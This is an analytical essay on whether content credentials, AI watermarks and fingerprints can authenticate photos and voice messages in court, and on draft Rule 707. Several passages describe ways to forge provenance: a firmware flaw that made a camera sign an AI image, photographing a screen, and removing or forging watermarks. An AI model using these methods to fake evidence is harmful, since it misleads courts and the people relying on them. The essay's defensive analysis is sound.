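In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added an authenticity service to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, soon found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) explains that the flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera accepted an unsigned picture as one of them and signed the result as authentic.

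PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later, more alarming demonstration by Horshack. He used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an airplane and encoded it in Nikon's raw file format. He then used a second Z6 III, without credentials enabled, to graft the data onto a skeleton raw file. When he ran the file through the first camera's multiple exposure mode, that camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image.

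Horshack got the camera to sign the picture with its private key, so he didn't need to steal the key. The hash was correct, the signature matched, and the certificate belonged to a Nikon camera. An expert who checked the picture that week could truthfully have told a court that it had a valid Nikon credential.

Nikon suspended the service on September 5, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* later reported that the company would revoke every certificate it had issued, which Golaszewski and colleagues say it did in November. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites continued to accept the forgeries. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested an AI image signed with Horshack's method in 2026, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid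 and another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

Even a perfect revocation check would force the court to choose between rejecting genuine pictures and accepting fakes. Suppose that before November, photographers had taken 2,000 genuine pictures with the affected cameras and forgers had made three fakes. A validator that rejects everything signed with a revoked certificate rejects all 2,003. One that accepts pictures timestamped before the revocation accepts the three fakes too. The court cannot use dates to separate them because the flaw existed from the first day of the service. A photographer with a genuine picture would have to rely on the camera's other files and on testimony about taking the picture.

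A stolen key could do more damage than Horshack's method, which required him to prepare each fake and pass it through a camera. Someone who had copied the private key could sign thousands of files on a laptop, and the manufacturer might not find out for months. Manufacturers can limit the damage by giving each device its own key, so that an authority can revoke one camera's certificate without affecting the others.

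### A genuine camera pointed at a screen

Forgers can get a signed fake without exploiting a software flaw by displaying the fake on a good monitor and photographing it with a camera that signs its images. Horshack's first experiment used a photo of a screenshot. The camera records real light, and its clock and location can both be right, so every assertion in the credential can be true.

How much a credential helps the court depends on how many forgers would use this method. Suppose every genuine picture from the wife's model of phone has a valid credential, and one forger in ten would get one by photographing a screen with that model, while the rest could not get one. A credential would then be ten times as likely on a genuine picture as on a fake, and a judge who started at even odds should end up about 91 percent confident that the picture is genuine. If half of forgers used the method,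 the ratio would drop to two and the judge's confidence to 67 percent. These figures are invented, but photographing a screen takes no special skill, and forgers who read about credentials will soon learn of the method.

An analyst can look for signs that the camera photographed a screen. The monitor's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's grid and leave wavy bands, and the glass may reflect the room. A forger can reduce these signs with a sharper monitor, a dark room and a slightly blurred focus.

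Depth data makes the trick of photographing a screen harder. C2PA has a standard assertion for a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. Some phones measure distance with laser pulses, and others compare the views from two lenses. For a flat screen, the distance *z* at the point (*u*, *v*) in the picture follows the equation 1/*z* = *au* + *bv* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the screen's position and tilt. Software can find the values that fit best and measure how far the scene departs from the plane they describe. In a photograph of the real smashed door, the handle, the splintered edges and the floor in front would not fit the equation.

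The test cannot help with a picture of something flat, such as a handwritten threat or an undamaged wall. Phone depth sensors are coarse and work only at short range, and a determined forger could project the fake onto a rough cardboard model. The expert also has to know how the phone made the depth map, because some software estimates depth from a single ordinary picture and would produce a convincing map of a hallway from a photograph of a screen showing one.

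### Secure hardware and certified products

Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the credential, and that manufacturers need to build secure enclaves into their hardware. A secure enclave is a part of the chip that isolates the private key, so other software can use it to sign data but cannot read the key. Offline cameras are a particular problem because the owner has physical access to the device and can spend months attacking it without the manufacturer seeing.

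An enclave alone would not have stopped Horshack, because he didn't need to read the key. The manufacturer also has to protect the route from the sensor to the enclave, so that the enclave signs only data the sensor has just produced. This is harder on a phone, where software routinely merges several frames and sharpens the result to produce a picture. Even with a protected route, a camera can still sign a photograph of a fake image displayed on a monitor.

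C2PA also runs a conformance program that certifies products and publishes a register of them. According to Young and colleagues, since version 2.3 the program has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates, so that validators can distinguish a well-protected device from a weak one. Golaszewski and colleagues are much more critical, reporting that certification relies largely on companies' claims about their own products, with no examination of how the products work or of their source code.

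The accounts differ partly because Microsoft's report covers security levels for the devices that sign, while the researchers object that the program sets no security requirements for validators. The researchers also began by testing an early version of the program, 0.1. But a security level is of little use to a court unless someone independent has checked that the device meets it. The expert should report the level along with the result, and the opponent should be able to ask how the manufacturer earned it.

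Public tools may hide some of the information that an expert needs. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, to avoid confusion, while giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. That seems reasonable for social media. In court, both sides' experts would need the same access, or one could not check what the other had seen.

### What a credential reveals about the photographer

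A credential that records more information gives the court more to check but leaves the photographer with less privacy. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, products using the C2PA standard can automatically record the precise place where someone made a file and details about its creator. If a wife has moved to a shelter and photographs her injuries there, her lawyer could reveal the address to her husband just by handing over the original file.

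She can use an app to remove the location, but the new manifest will list the removal, and her husband's lawyer may ask what she is hiding. A judge could deal with this by looking at the original privately. C2PA's implementation guidance also describes encrypting details about the capture device so that only people with the key can read them. A neutral examiner could then read the details without the husband seeing them.

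A certificate can identify a person even if it does not contain a name. If a phone signed every photo and video with the same certificate, anyone could match an anonymous video of police violence to family photos the same person had posted. The manufacturer can prevent this by giving the phone a supply of certificates, each of which it uses only once. To revoke all of a stolen phone's certificates, however, the manufacturer needs a record of which phone received which certificates, and a court might order it to hand that record over.

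*Identity Assertion*, a specification from Creator Assertions, lets a named person document their connection to a file, separately from the device's signature. A news agency could use it to show that a picture came from its own photographer, but it would be dangerous for someone secretly filming a militia. It would also add little to the wife's case, because anyone who could unlock her phone might be able to sign in her name. She can instead testify that she took the picture, and her husband's lawyer can cross-examine her.

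## Watermarks and what their presence or absence shows

Many apps strip the credential from a picture, and so do screenshots. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. AI companies mainly use watermarks to label what their own software makes, so a watermark in the threatening voice message would suggest that AI made it, which would help the husband.

### How software hides and reads a mark

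In one simple older watermarking method, a program uses a secret key to pick 40,000 pixels of a photograph at random and makes each one brighter by one step on a 256-step scale. It then makes another 40,000 darker by one step. People can't see such small changes, but anyone with the key can easily detect them with software that compares the average brightness of the two groups. If individual pixels vary by about 50 steps, the two averages typically differ by about 0.35 steps in an unmarked picture and about 2 in the marked one. The program can hide a longer message by using different pixels for each bit.

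Cropping defeats this method because the decoder then looks for the pixels in the wrong places. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with such changes by training two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder alters a picture slightly to embed a message. Training software then compresses, crops, rotates or recolors the picture, and the decoder tries to recover the message. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while keeping the visible change below a limit. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover.

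SynthID's encoder works on finished images, so Google can use it with any image generator. The decoder scores how likely it is that a watermark is present and separately reads the message it carries, which can distinguish between companies or models. In SynthID-O, the version for outside companies, the message is 136 bits long.

### Generator marks, pointer marks and fingerprints

A generator mark such as SynthID indicates that a participating company's AI made or edited the file. A pointer mark contains an identification number for a credential stored on a server. Suppose the wife's editing app added a pointer mark to her picture of the smashed door, and a messaging app then stripped the credential from the file. Her lawyer could decode the number, fetch the stored credential, and see which phone took the picture and that someone cropped it. A pointer mark alone does not indicate AI use,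 because the credential may describe a camera or an image generator.

Fingerprinting software computes a short description of a file's content and searches a database for similar descriptions, without adding anything to the file. One simple kind shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid of gray squares and records whether each is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. Compressing the picture changes few of those bits, but it completely changes the hash that an examiner uses to verify a copy.

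Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check each possible match. Gowal and colleagues add that false matches become more common as the database grows, and that companies may have to delete old entries. Still, a voice-cloning company that had kept fingerprints of its output could check whether the threatening message came from its service, even if the message had no watermark.

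### How many bits have to match

Suppose a mark is 32 bits long and a decoder counts it as found when at least 28 bits match. The decoder also produces 32 bits for an unmarked file, and some will match by chance. If each bit has an even chance of matching, independently of the others, there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, equally likely results. Of these, 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449 have at least 28 matches, so about one unmarked file in 100,000 passes. Requiring all 32 bits to match would make false matches far rarer, but the decoder would then miss a real mark if compression damaged a single bit.

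The result depends heavily on the bits being independent. Suppose the bits came in 16 pairs, and both bits in a pair always matched or failed together. An unmarked file would then pass whenever at least 14 pairs matched, which would happen about once in 480 files. Gowal and colleagues note that real bits usually do not behave like fair coin flips. An expert who tells a court "one in 100,000" should therefore say whether the figure comes from the formula or from tests on real unmarked files.

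The formula also assumes that the expert is looking for one particular mark. If the expert compares the file with the marks of 1,000 customers, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 1 percent.

For SynthID, Gowal and colleagues prefer to compare the file's score with the scores of known unmarked files. Suppose 4 of 9,999 unmarked files score at least as high as the disputed one. The *p*-value, which measures how unusual such a score would be for an unmarked file, is (1 + 4)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. The software can make the same comparison with marked files and report no result when the outcome is unclear. This method does not require independent bits, but the comparison files have to resemble the disputed one, so clean studio recordings would be a poor comparison for a voicemail.

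### What survives compression, cropping and re-recording

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday changes, including compression and cropping. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly found a mark in 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest version of each change. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark, on 500 AI-generated pictures and counted a mark as found if at least 75 percent of the bits matched.

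| Mark | Change to the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 30 changes at random strengths | Decoder found 99.98% of marks |
| SynthID-O | The same changes at their harshest | Decoder found 99.72% of marks |
| SynthID-O | Harshest combinations of changes | Decoder found 98.06% of marks |
| Pixel Seal | JPEG compression at quality 80 | At least 97.3% of bits correct in every picture |
| Pixel Seal | 10% crop, then resizing | At least 90.2% of bits correct in every picture |
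| Pixel Seal | Simulated screenshot | At least 90.6% of bits correct in every picture |

These are strong results, although Google was testing its own product. The best competing mark in its comparison survived the harshest changes only 83 percent of the time. But reading the message in a mark is harder than detecting the mark. After the harshest combinations of changes, SynthID-O's decoder got about 89 percent of the message bits right, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong. Without error correction, a company might be able to tell a court that a SynthID mark was present but not which customer's software had added it.

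Pixel Seal's decoder found no marks in the 500 unmarked pictures, but a test of that size only shows that the false-match rate is probably below 0.6 percent.

SynthID has also worked outside the laboratory, exposing a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark was still readable after people took screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms.

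A screenshot copies pixels directly, whereas photographing a screen or holding a second phone up to a speaker passes the content through air, a lens or a microphone. Neither study measured this kind of re-recording, and there appear to be no published figures for how well SynthID's audio mark survives it. The gap matters for the copy that the wife's sister made with her own phone, and also for ordinary voicemail. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, SynthID hides its audio mark in the frequency components of the sound, and a conventional phone call discards many of those.

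### What a decoded mark is worth

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Rijo explains that "Watermark detected" means an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" does not rule out AI, because the file may come from a model without SynthID, or heavy changes may have damaged the mark. According to the site's FAQ, false detections also occur, but very rarely.

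Suppose 30 percent of fake voice messages contain a readable mark, and the decoder wrongly finds one in 0.1 percent of genuine messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them fake, the decoder would flag 6 fakes and about 1 genuine message. About 86 percent of the flagged messages would be fake, compared with 27 percent for the detector in the earlier example, so a decoded mark is strong evidence of AI. A missing mark is very weak evidence that a message is genuine, because the other 993 messages would still include 14 fakes, or 1.4 percent, compared with 2 percent originally.

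The 30 percent figure is invented, and forgers can lower the real one by choosing a generator that adds no mark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to have no marks.

A mark also doesn't show that AI invented the whole scene. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that Google Photos adds SynthID to photographs edited with one of its generative tools. If the wife had used that tool to replace the pile of laundry instead of cropping it out, her picture would have a mark even though the smashed door was real. For pictures, the detector website reports only whether a mark exists, so the judge would need to see the original photograph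 to learn what had changed.

For audio and video, the website also shows which segments contain a mark. If the only marked part of a long voicemail were the four seconds containing a threat, that would suggest someone had inserted the threat into a genuine message. But the absence of a mark would not rule out a small edit. Google says some picture edits, such as changing the color of a small flower in the background, may be too small to mark. One altered word in a voicemail might also be too small.

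### Marks on genuine recordings

People can remove watermarks or add them to genuine content. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost perfectly from images and audio with little loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. For example, they train SynthID to tie each watermark to the content of its picture, so a watermark copied to another picture is less likely to work.

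In court, a forged mark could do more damage than a removed one, because it can discredit a genuine recording, while a careful judge would give little weight to the absence of a mark anyway. With the figures above, a mark is 300 times as likely in a fake message as in a genuine one, so a judge who started at even odds would end up more than 99 percent confident that a marked message was fake. If somebody manages to add a mark to 5 percent of genuine messages, the ratio falls to about 6 and the judge's confidence to about 85 percent. The chance of forgery then matters far more than the decoder's own error rate.

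A genuine mark can also cause this confusion. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or vice versa. In one scenario, someone uses an AI tool to make an insignificant edit to a real photograph. The tool correctly adds its mark, and a checking site that reads only the mark labels the photograph as AI-generated. The researchers recommend that checking sites show where the edit was and what the original looked like.

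The wife could answer such an attack with the original file on her phone, especially if her lawyer had sent its hash to the other side on the first day. If that file has no mark but her husband's copy has one, somebody probably changed the copy. Both sides should therefore run the decoder on the earliest file available. Gowal and colleagues also suggest requiring the picture to match a fingerprint in the AI company's database, so that a forged mark alone would not be enough. This check works only while the company still has the fingerprint.

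### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Software that checks credentials normally ignores watermarks, and watermark decoders ignore credentials. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports a test of what happens when the two conflict. The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added Pixel Seal watermarks. They gave one set of copies a credential that disclosed the use of AI, and another set a credential that listed only an edit in a photo program. Both credentials had valid signatures, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose AI generation.

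The researchers submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site described the picture as AI-generated when it carried the first credential and as edited by a person when it carried the second. The site warned that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognized authority would not have caused that warning.

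The researchers then tested a simple remedy, which was to flag any file that has an AI watermark but whose valid credential does not mention AI. This check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the check is reliable, because nobody tried to remove the marks. Every picture in the test was also AI-generated, so the experiment can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine signed photograph. The researchers call a file with this conflict an "authenticated fake," but a genuine photograph with a forged mark would produce the same result. An honest person would also produce it by opening an AI picture in an ordinary editor that did not check for marks.

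| Credential | AI mark | Most natural reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, names a camera | Not found | The camera took the picture | The camera photographed a fake on a screen |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | AI made or edited the picture | AI changed only a minor detail |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Someone left AI out of the record | A forged mark, or an editor that did not check for marks |
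| Missing or invalid | Found | AI made or edited the picture | A forged mark, or a minor AI edit |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | None | Nearly anything |

Running both checks is still worthwhile because it takes little extra effort once both tools are available. If the results conflict, the judge should ask for earlier versions of the file and testimony from whoever edited it.

### Which combinations support high confidence

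Young and colleagues studied combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints for Microsoft by working through possible cases instead of testing files. They assumed that a company makes and signs its content in a secure online system, and that both the watermark and the fingerprint lead back to a stored credential. They listed what each check could return after various attacks and errors, and identified 60 possible combinations.

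Twenty of the combinations support high confidence, all through one of two routes. In the first, the file still has its credential, the credential passes validation, and its hash matches the file. In the second, the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file. High confidence here means the file is the one the company signed and nobody has changed the credential.

Both routes require an exact hash match, which seriously limits their use for evidence that people have shared. If a messaging app compresses the wife's picture and strips its credential, a pointer mark may still lead to the right credential, but the hash will not match. Young and colleagues would give that result low confidence. They also give low confidence to a fingerprint match without a valid credential.

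Some of the 60 combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. The researchers expect most files to produce no usable result until more people use credentials. Their standard is also stricter than a court's, since they wanted to decide what a public website could safely display. A judge applying the sufficiency standard can compare the wife's compressed picture with a thumbnail in the stored credential and hear her testify that she took it. The comparison and testimony together could easily be enough to admit the picture.

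### A separate decoder for each company

A decoder can find only the marks it was built to read. AIhub (2025) pointed out that Google's first detector could not recognize something made with ChatGPT. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, and Google's website now reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that support for Apple is coming soon. The wider coverage is an improvement, but someone with a suspicious recording may still have to try several companies' decoders, and a clean result from one does not rule out the others' marks.

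Two tools from the same company can give different results for the same file. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that the Gemini chatbot recognizes only marks from Google's own AI, so the website could find a mark in an OpenAI picture that Gemini would miss. The help page also says that a missing mark means Google's AI did not make the file. A court should not rely on that statement, because the same page says that repeated changes can make a mark undetectable.

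Chatbots can add their own errors. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first responded that the picture contained signs of manipulation with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and then that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded a second file in the same chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the result for the first. Google said it had fixed the problem. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a record from the decoder itself.

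Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn to defeat a watermark by repeatedly querying its decoder, which gives companies a good reason to restrict access. But restricted access prevents the opposing expert from checking the error rate. To show with reasonable confidence that false matches occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of files, an expert would have to test about 3,000 unmarked files and find no false matches. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day, so this would take about 300 days. According to Rijo, Google's detector website also has daily limits and bans automated bulk checking.

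Publishing the decoder would let anyone test it, but Gowal and colleagues say that marks are particularly easy to remove when the models are open. A court could instead ask the company to run a blind test. The two sides' experts would prepare a batch of marked and unmarked recordings similar to the disputed one, and the company would score each without knowing which were marked. The company should also record the decoder's version, since it can update the decoder at any time and a later version may give a different score.

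## How technical proof is admitted, and where the law presumes it sound

A judge has to admit a content credential before it can count as evidence, and no published American decision appears to have considered whether one meets the rules of evidence. In a December 2025 article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted in its agenda book, Rewald and Simon wrote that the question "remains to be adequately tested in courtrooms." Lawyers therefore have to reason from the rules and from decisions about other digital records.

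### A signed photograph whose photographer won't testify

If the wife testifies, she hardly needs the credential on her picture of the smashed door, because she can say that she took the picture and that the door looked like that. But victims in domestic violence cases often refuse to testify. If prosecutors charge her husband and she refuses, they have her phone and the signed original, but no witness who saw the door that morning.

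Federal Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result." Two processes matter here, because the phone hashed and signed what its sensor recorded, and a validator later checked the signature and traced the certificate to a trust list. An examiner who knows only the validator can't show that the phone's process is accurate. The judge applies the lenient sufficiency standard to this showing.

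The prosecutors can use written certificates for much of this showing. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify that an electronic process produces accurate results, and Rule 902(14) has let one certify that a copy matches the original data, normally by comparing hashes. The prosecutors would want both certificates, since a perfect copy of the picture can still contain a worthless credential. Each certificate must include what a live witness would have had to say. The prosecutors must also give the husband reasonable written notice before trial and a chance to inspect the records and certificates.

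That notice may come late. Jami Johnson, a federal defender in Arizona, told the committee that certificates for tribal records, which follow the same notice rule, typically arrive a week before trial, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. A week is long enough to interview a record keeper but probably too short to hire an expert and test a validator.

Courts disagree about how much a certificate or witness must explain. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had collected from an encrypted phone network. Their certificate stated in general terms that the files came from a storage medium containing data the police had captured. The defense had three experts ready to challenge the spreadsheets, partly on the ground that AI had probably helped create them. The court refused to admit the spreadsheets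 on the certificate alone, because it did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi federal court rejected certificates for a UPS truck's movement data because they did not address the system's accuracy.

A federal appeals court required much less in *United States v. Gafford* (2025). A woman whose mail had gone missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother. She then mailed it to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but the court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9).

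One successful test is weak evidence of reliability, since a device that works only one time in twenty could still pass it. The prosecutors could do slightly better with the wife's phone by photographing a coffee cup, confirming that the credential validates, then changing a pixel and confirming that validation fails. That might be enough under *Gafford*. But Nikon's flawed camera would have passed the same test, because it signed ordinary photographs correctly, even though it also signed the flying pug.

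A certificate modeled on the one in *Gogic* might state only that the picture "passed C2PA validation." A better one would identify the phone model, the signer, the trust list and the validator's version, attach the detailed status codes, and explain how the phone protects its key. The husband could still object that the result is unreliable, because a Rule 902(13) certificate establishes only authenticity.

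### Captions, certificates and the right to confront a witness

Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Federal Rule 801 limits the term to statements by people. The time and model that the phone recorded automatically are therefore not hearsay, even if they are wrong. The wife's caption, "what he did last night," is hearsay if prosecutors offer it to prove who broke the door.

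In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the appeals court ruled that a Google Earth marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it and labeled it with coordinates. A marker that a person had placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay. C2PA's division between "created" and "gathered" assertions does not separate software output from human statements in the same way, since a gathered assertion may come from other software with no human author, so a lawyer has to find out who or what supplied each entry in the manifest.

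The judge might admit the caption under the exception for statements made in the stress of a startling event, though "last night" suggests that the wife had time to reflect. Even then, her husband could invoke the Sixth Amendment, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. It covers "testimonial" statements, broadly those that people make to serve as evidence in a prosecution. If she wrote the caption for the police and then refused to testify, the judge would probably have to exclude it. (In the protective-order hearing, which is civil, this right does not apply.)

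The phone's automatic data should not raise a confrontation problem. Committee member John Siffert and two colleagues write in an agenda-book article that the confrontation requirement does not apply to machine-generated evidence, because it is not testimonial. But examiners write certificates for use at trial. Capra told the committee that every federal circuit has rejected confrontation challenges to business-record certificates that merely authenticate an existing record. A certificate that two hashes match is close to that kind of certificate. A validator's report is a harder case, because an examiner creates it for the prosecution and may have to interpret the status codes.

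In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not relay an absent analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for the expert's own opinion. Furman reports that lower courts are split on whether an expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them, and that most appear not to allow it. If one examiner ran the validator and concluded that the picture was genuine, prosecutors would be wise to call that examiner rather than a colleague who has read the report.

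### Nineteen opinions on Rule 901(b)(9)

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, identifies nineteen federal court opinions that discussed authentication under the rule, based on a search of two legal databases covering January 2020 to April 2026. Twelve came from civil cases and seven from criminal cases. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in twelve of the nineteen.

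Nearly all the disputes involved data from phones, computers, GPS units and similar devices, and the essay mentions no content credentials. The closest example is an arbitration agreement signed in an employer's electronic document system.

In the nineteen opinions, only two parties relied on Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate their evidence. The court identified it as a suitable method in ten cases, and the opponent raised it in eight, often to argue that the proponent should have used it. (These figures add up to twenty, so one case may be counted twice.) The evidence was at least potentially admissible in twelve cases. These include ten of the seventeen in which the proponent did not rely on the rule, so both parties who relied on it must also have succeeded. Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge.

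These counts don't show how often lawyers use the rule at trial. Judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody disputes, and the essay acknowledges that routine uses are probably missing from its sample.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). The other provisions of Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular letter, voice or picture, but this one concerns whether a system works. He argues that this is a question of validity, which judges should not decide under the lenient sufficiency standard. Some of the nineteen opinions confuse validity with authenticity. In an insurance case over a roof, a Louisiana federal court relied on an earlier statement that a party must establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy" to authenticate its images, which requires far more than showing that a screenshot came from Google Earth.

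Capra agrees that the provision mixes authenticity with reliability, but he hesitates to delete it because parties may need it for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. None of the nineteen opinions involved such a machine. The Texas Law Review essay still tentatively concludes that the rule should stay for now. Without it, a lay witness could present data from an ordinary computer system with no check on whether the system works.

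Keeping the provision seems right for content credentials too. Imwinkelried is correct that it is in the wrong place, but until another rule covers signature checks, it lets the husband demand proof that the phone and validator work.

### Draft Rule 707 and its redraft

Under Rule 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor, points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Similarly, the husband could testify that a chatbot called the voice message fake.

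The committee published its first solution, draft Rule 707, in August 2025. The draft would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would have to meet them. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments" but didn't define the term.

Of the 59 written comments, 3 supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and one group complained that it could cover household appliances. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts.

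Participants also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Thomas Allman wrote in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) that he had found no case in which a party tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing AI evidence without experts. Allman and Owens could both be right, since Allman searched reported cases for generative AI, while defenders also see unreported cases and other kinds of AI.

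In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft for further study. The redraft would apply to "a product of artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The proponent would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent would also have to give reasonable notice, so that the other side had a fair chance to respond. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

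The draft note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The proponent could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and show through validation studies that its error rate is low. This exception is sensible because a good test measures a system's mistakes directly, and even a system that often makes mistakes can have a plausible explanation.

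The draft note also suggests an instruction for jurors, who may have no witness to watch under cross-examination. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) tentatively approved such an instruction in November 2025. According to Siffert and his colleagues, that version warned jurors not to assume that machine output was reliable or unreliable just because a machine produced it. The May 2026 version warns them only against assuming it is reliable.

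The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal statute. It covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Read literally, this could include a thermostat, but the committee's minutes indicate a narrower aim. The committee changed the wording from "machine-generated" to exclude faxes, emails and phone extractions.

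The redraft could not take effect before December 2029 and may never do so. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project. Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead, with the existing exceptions helping judges decide which to admit. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. But Bellin's approach has a practical advantage in the chatbot example, because the wife could simply object to the hearsay and her husband would have to find an exception.

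### A detector, a watermark decoder and a signature check

The redraft would treat the main kinds of technical proof differently. The table covers cases where a party offers the result at trial without an expert.

| Result | Is it AI under the redraft? | Standard for the proponent | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score for the voice message | Yes | Reliability, more likely than not | Accuracy on compressed voicemails |
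| Neural watermark decoder's result | Almost certainly | Reliability, more likely than not | False-match rate, if outsiders can't test the decoder |
| Signature check on the picture | Probably not | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the process accurate | That the phone signs only what its sensor records |

The detector is the easiest to classify because it predicts whether a voice is synthetic, and a person who offered the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The husband would therefore need evidence that the detector works on recordings like this one. The draft note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, so a good score on studio recordings should not be enough.

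An expert who merely repeated the score would not solve the problem. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York trust dispute had checked his damages calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. He could not recall his prompts or explain how Copilot reached its answers. The court entered a single prompt into Copilot repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

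A neural watermark decoder also infers from data whether a mark is present. The older method, which compares pixel brightness, uses a fixed formula to detect the mark and probably would not count as AI. An expert can work through that formula by hand, which is some reason to treat the two methods differently, but both need testing on real unmarked files.

Under the draft note, courts would consider whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. A company that limits daily checks, bans bulk testing and updates its decoder without keeping old versions would do badly on both points. It could improve its position by agreeing to a blind test.

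A signature check is arithmetic, so any correct program will get the same answer from the same inputs. Owens and Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, drew a similar distinction for phone extraction software. They suggested that copying a phone's data might not need an expert, but using AI to identify the owner's key contacts should face more scrutiny.

The change in wording could therefore lower the standard for credentials. A validator produces machine-generated evidence and is hardly a simple scientific instrument, so the 2025 draft might well have required proof of its reliability by a preponderance of the evidence. Under the redraft, the sufficiency standard would probably apply unless the proponent called an expert to interpret the result.

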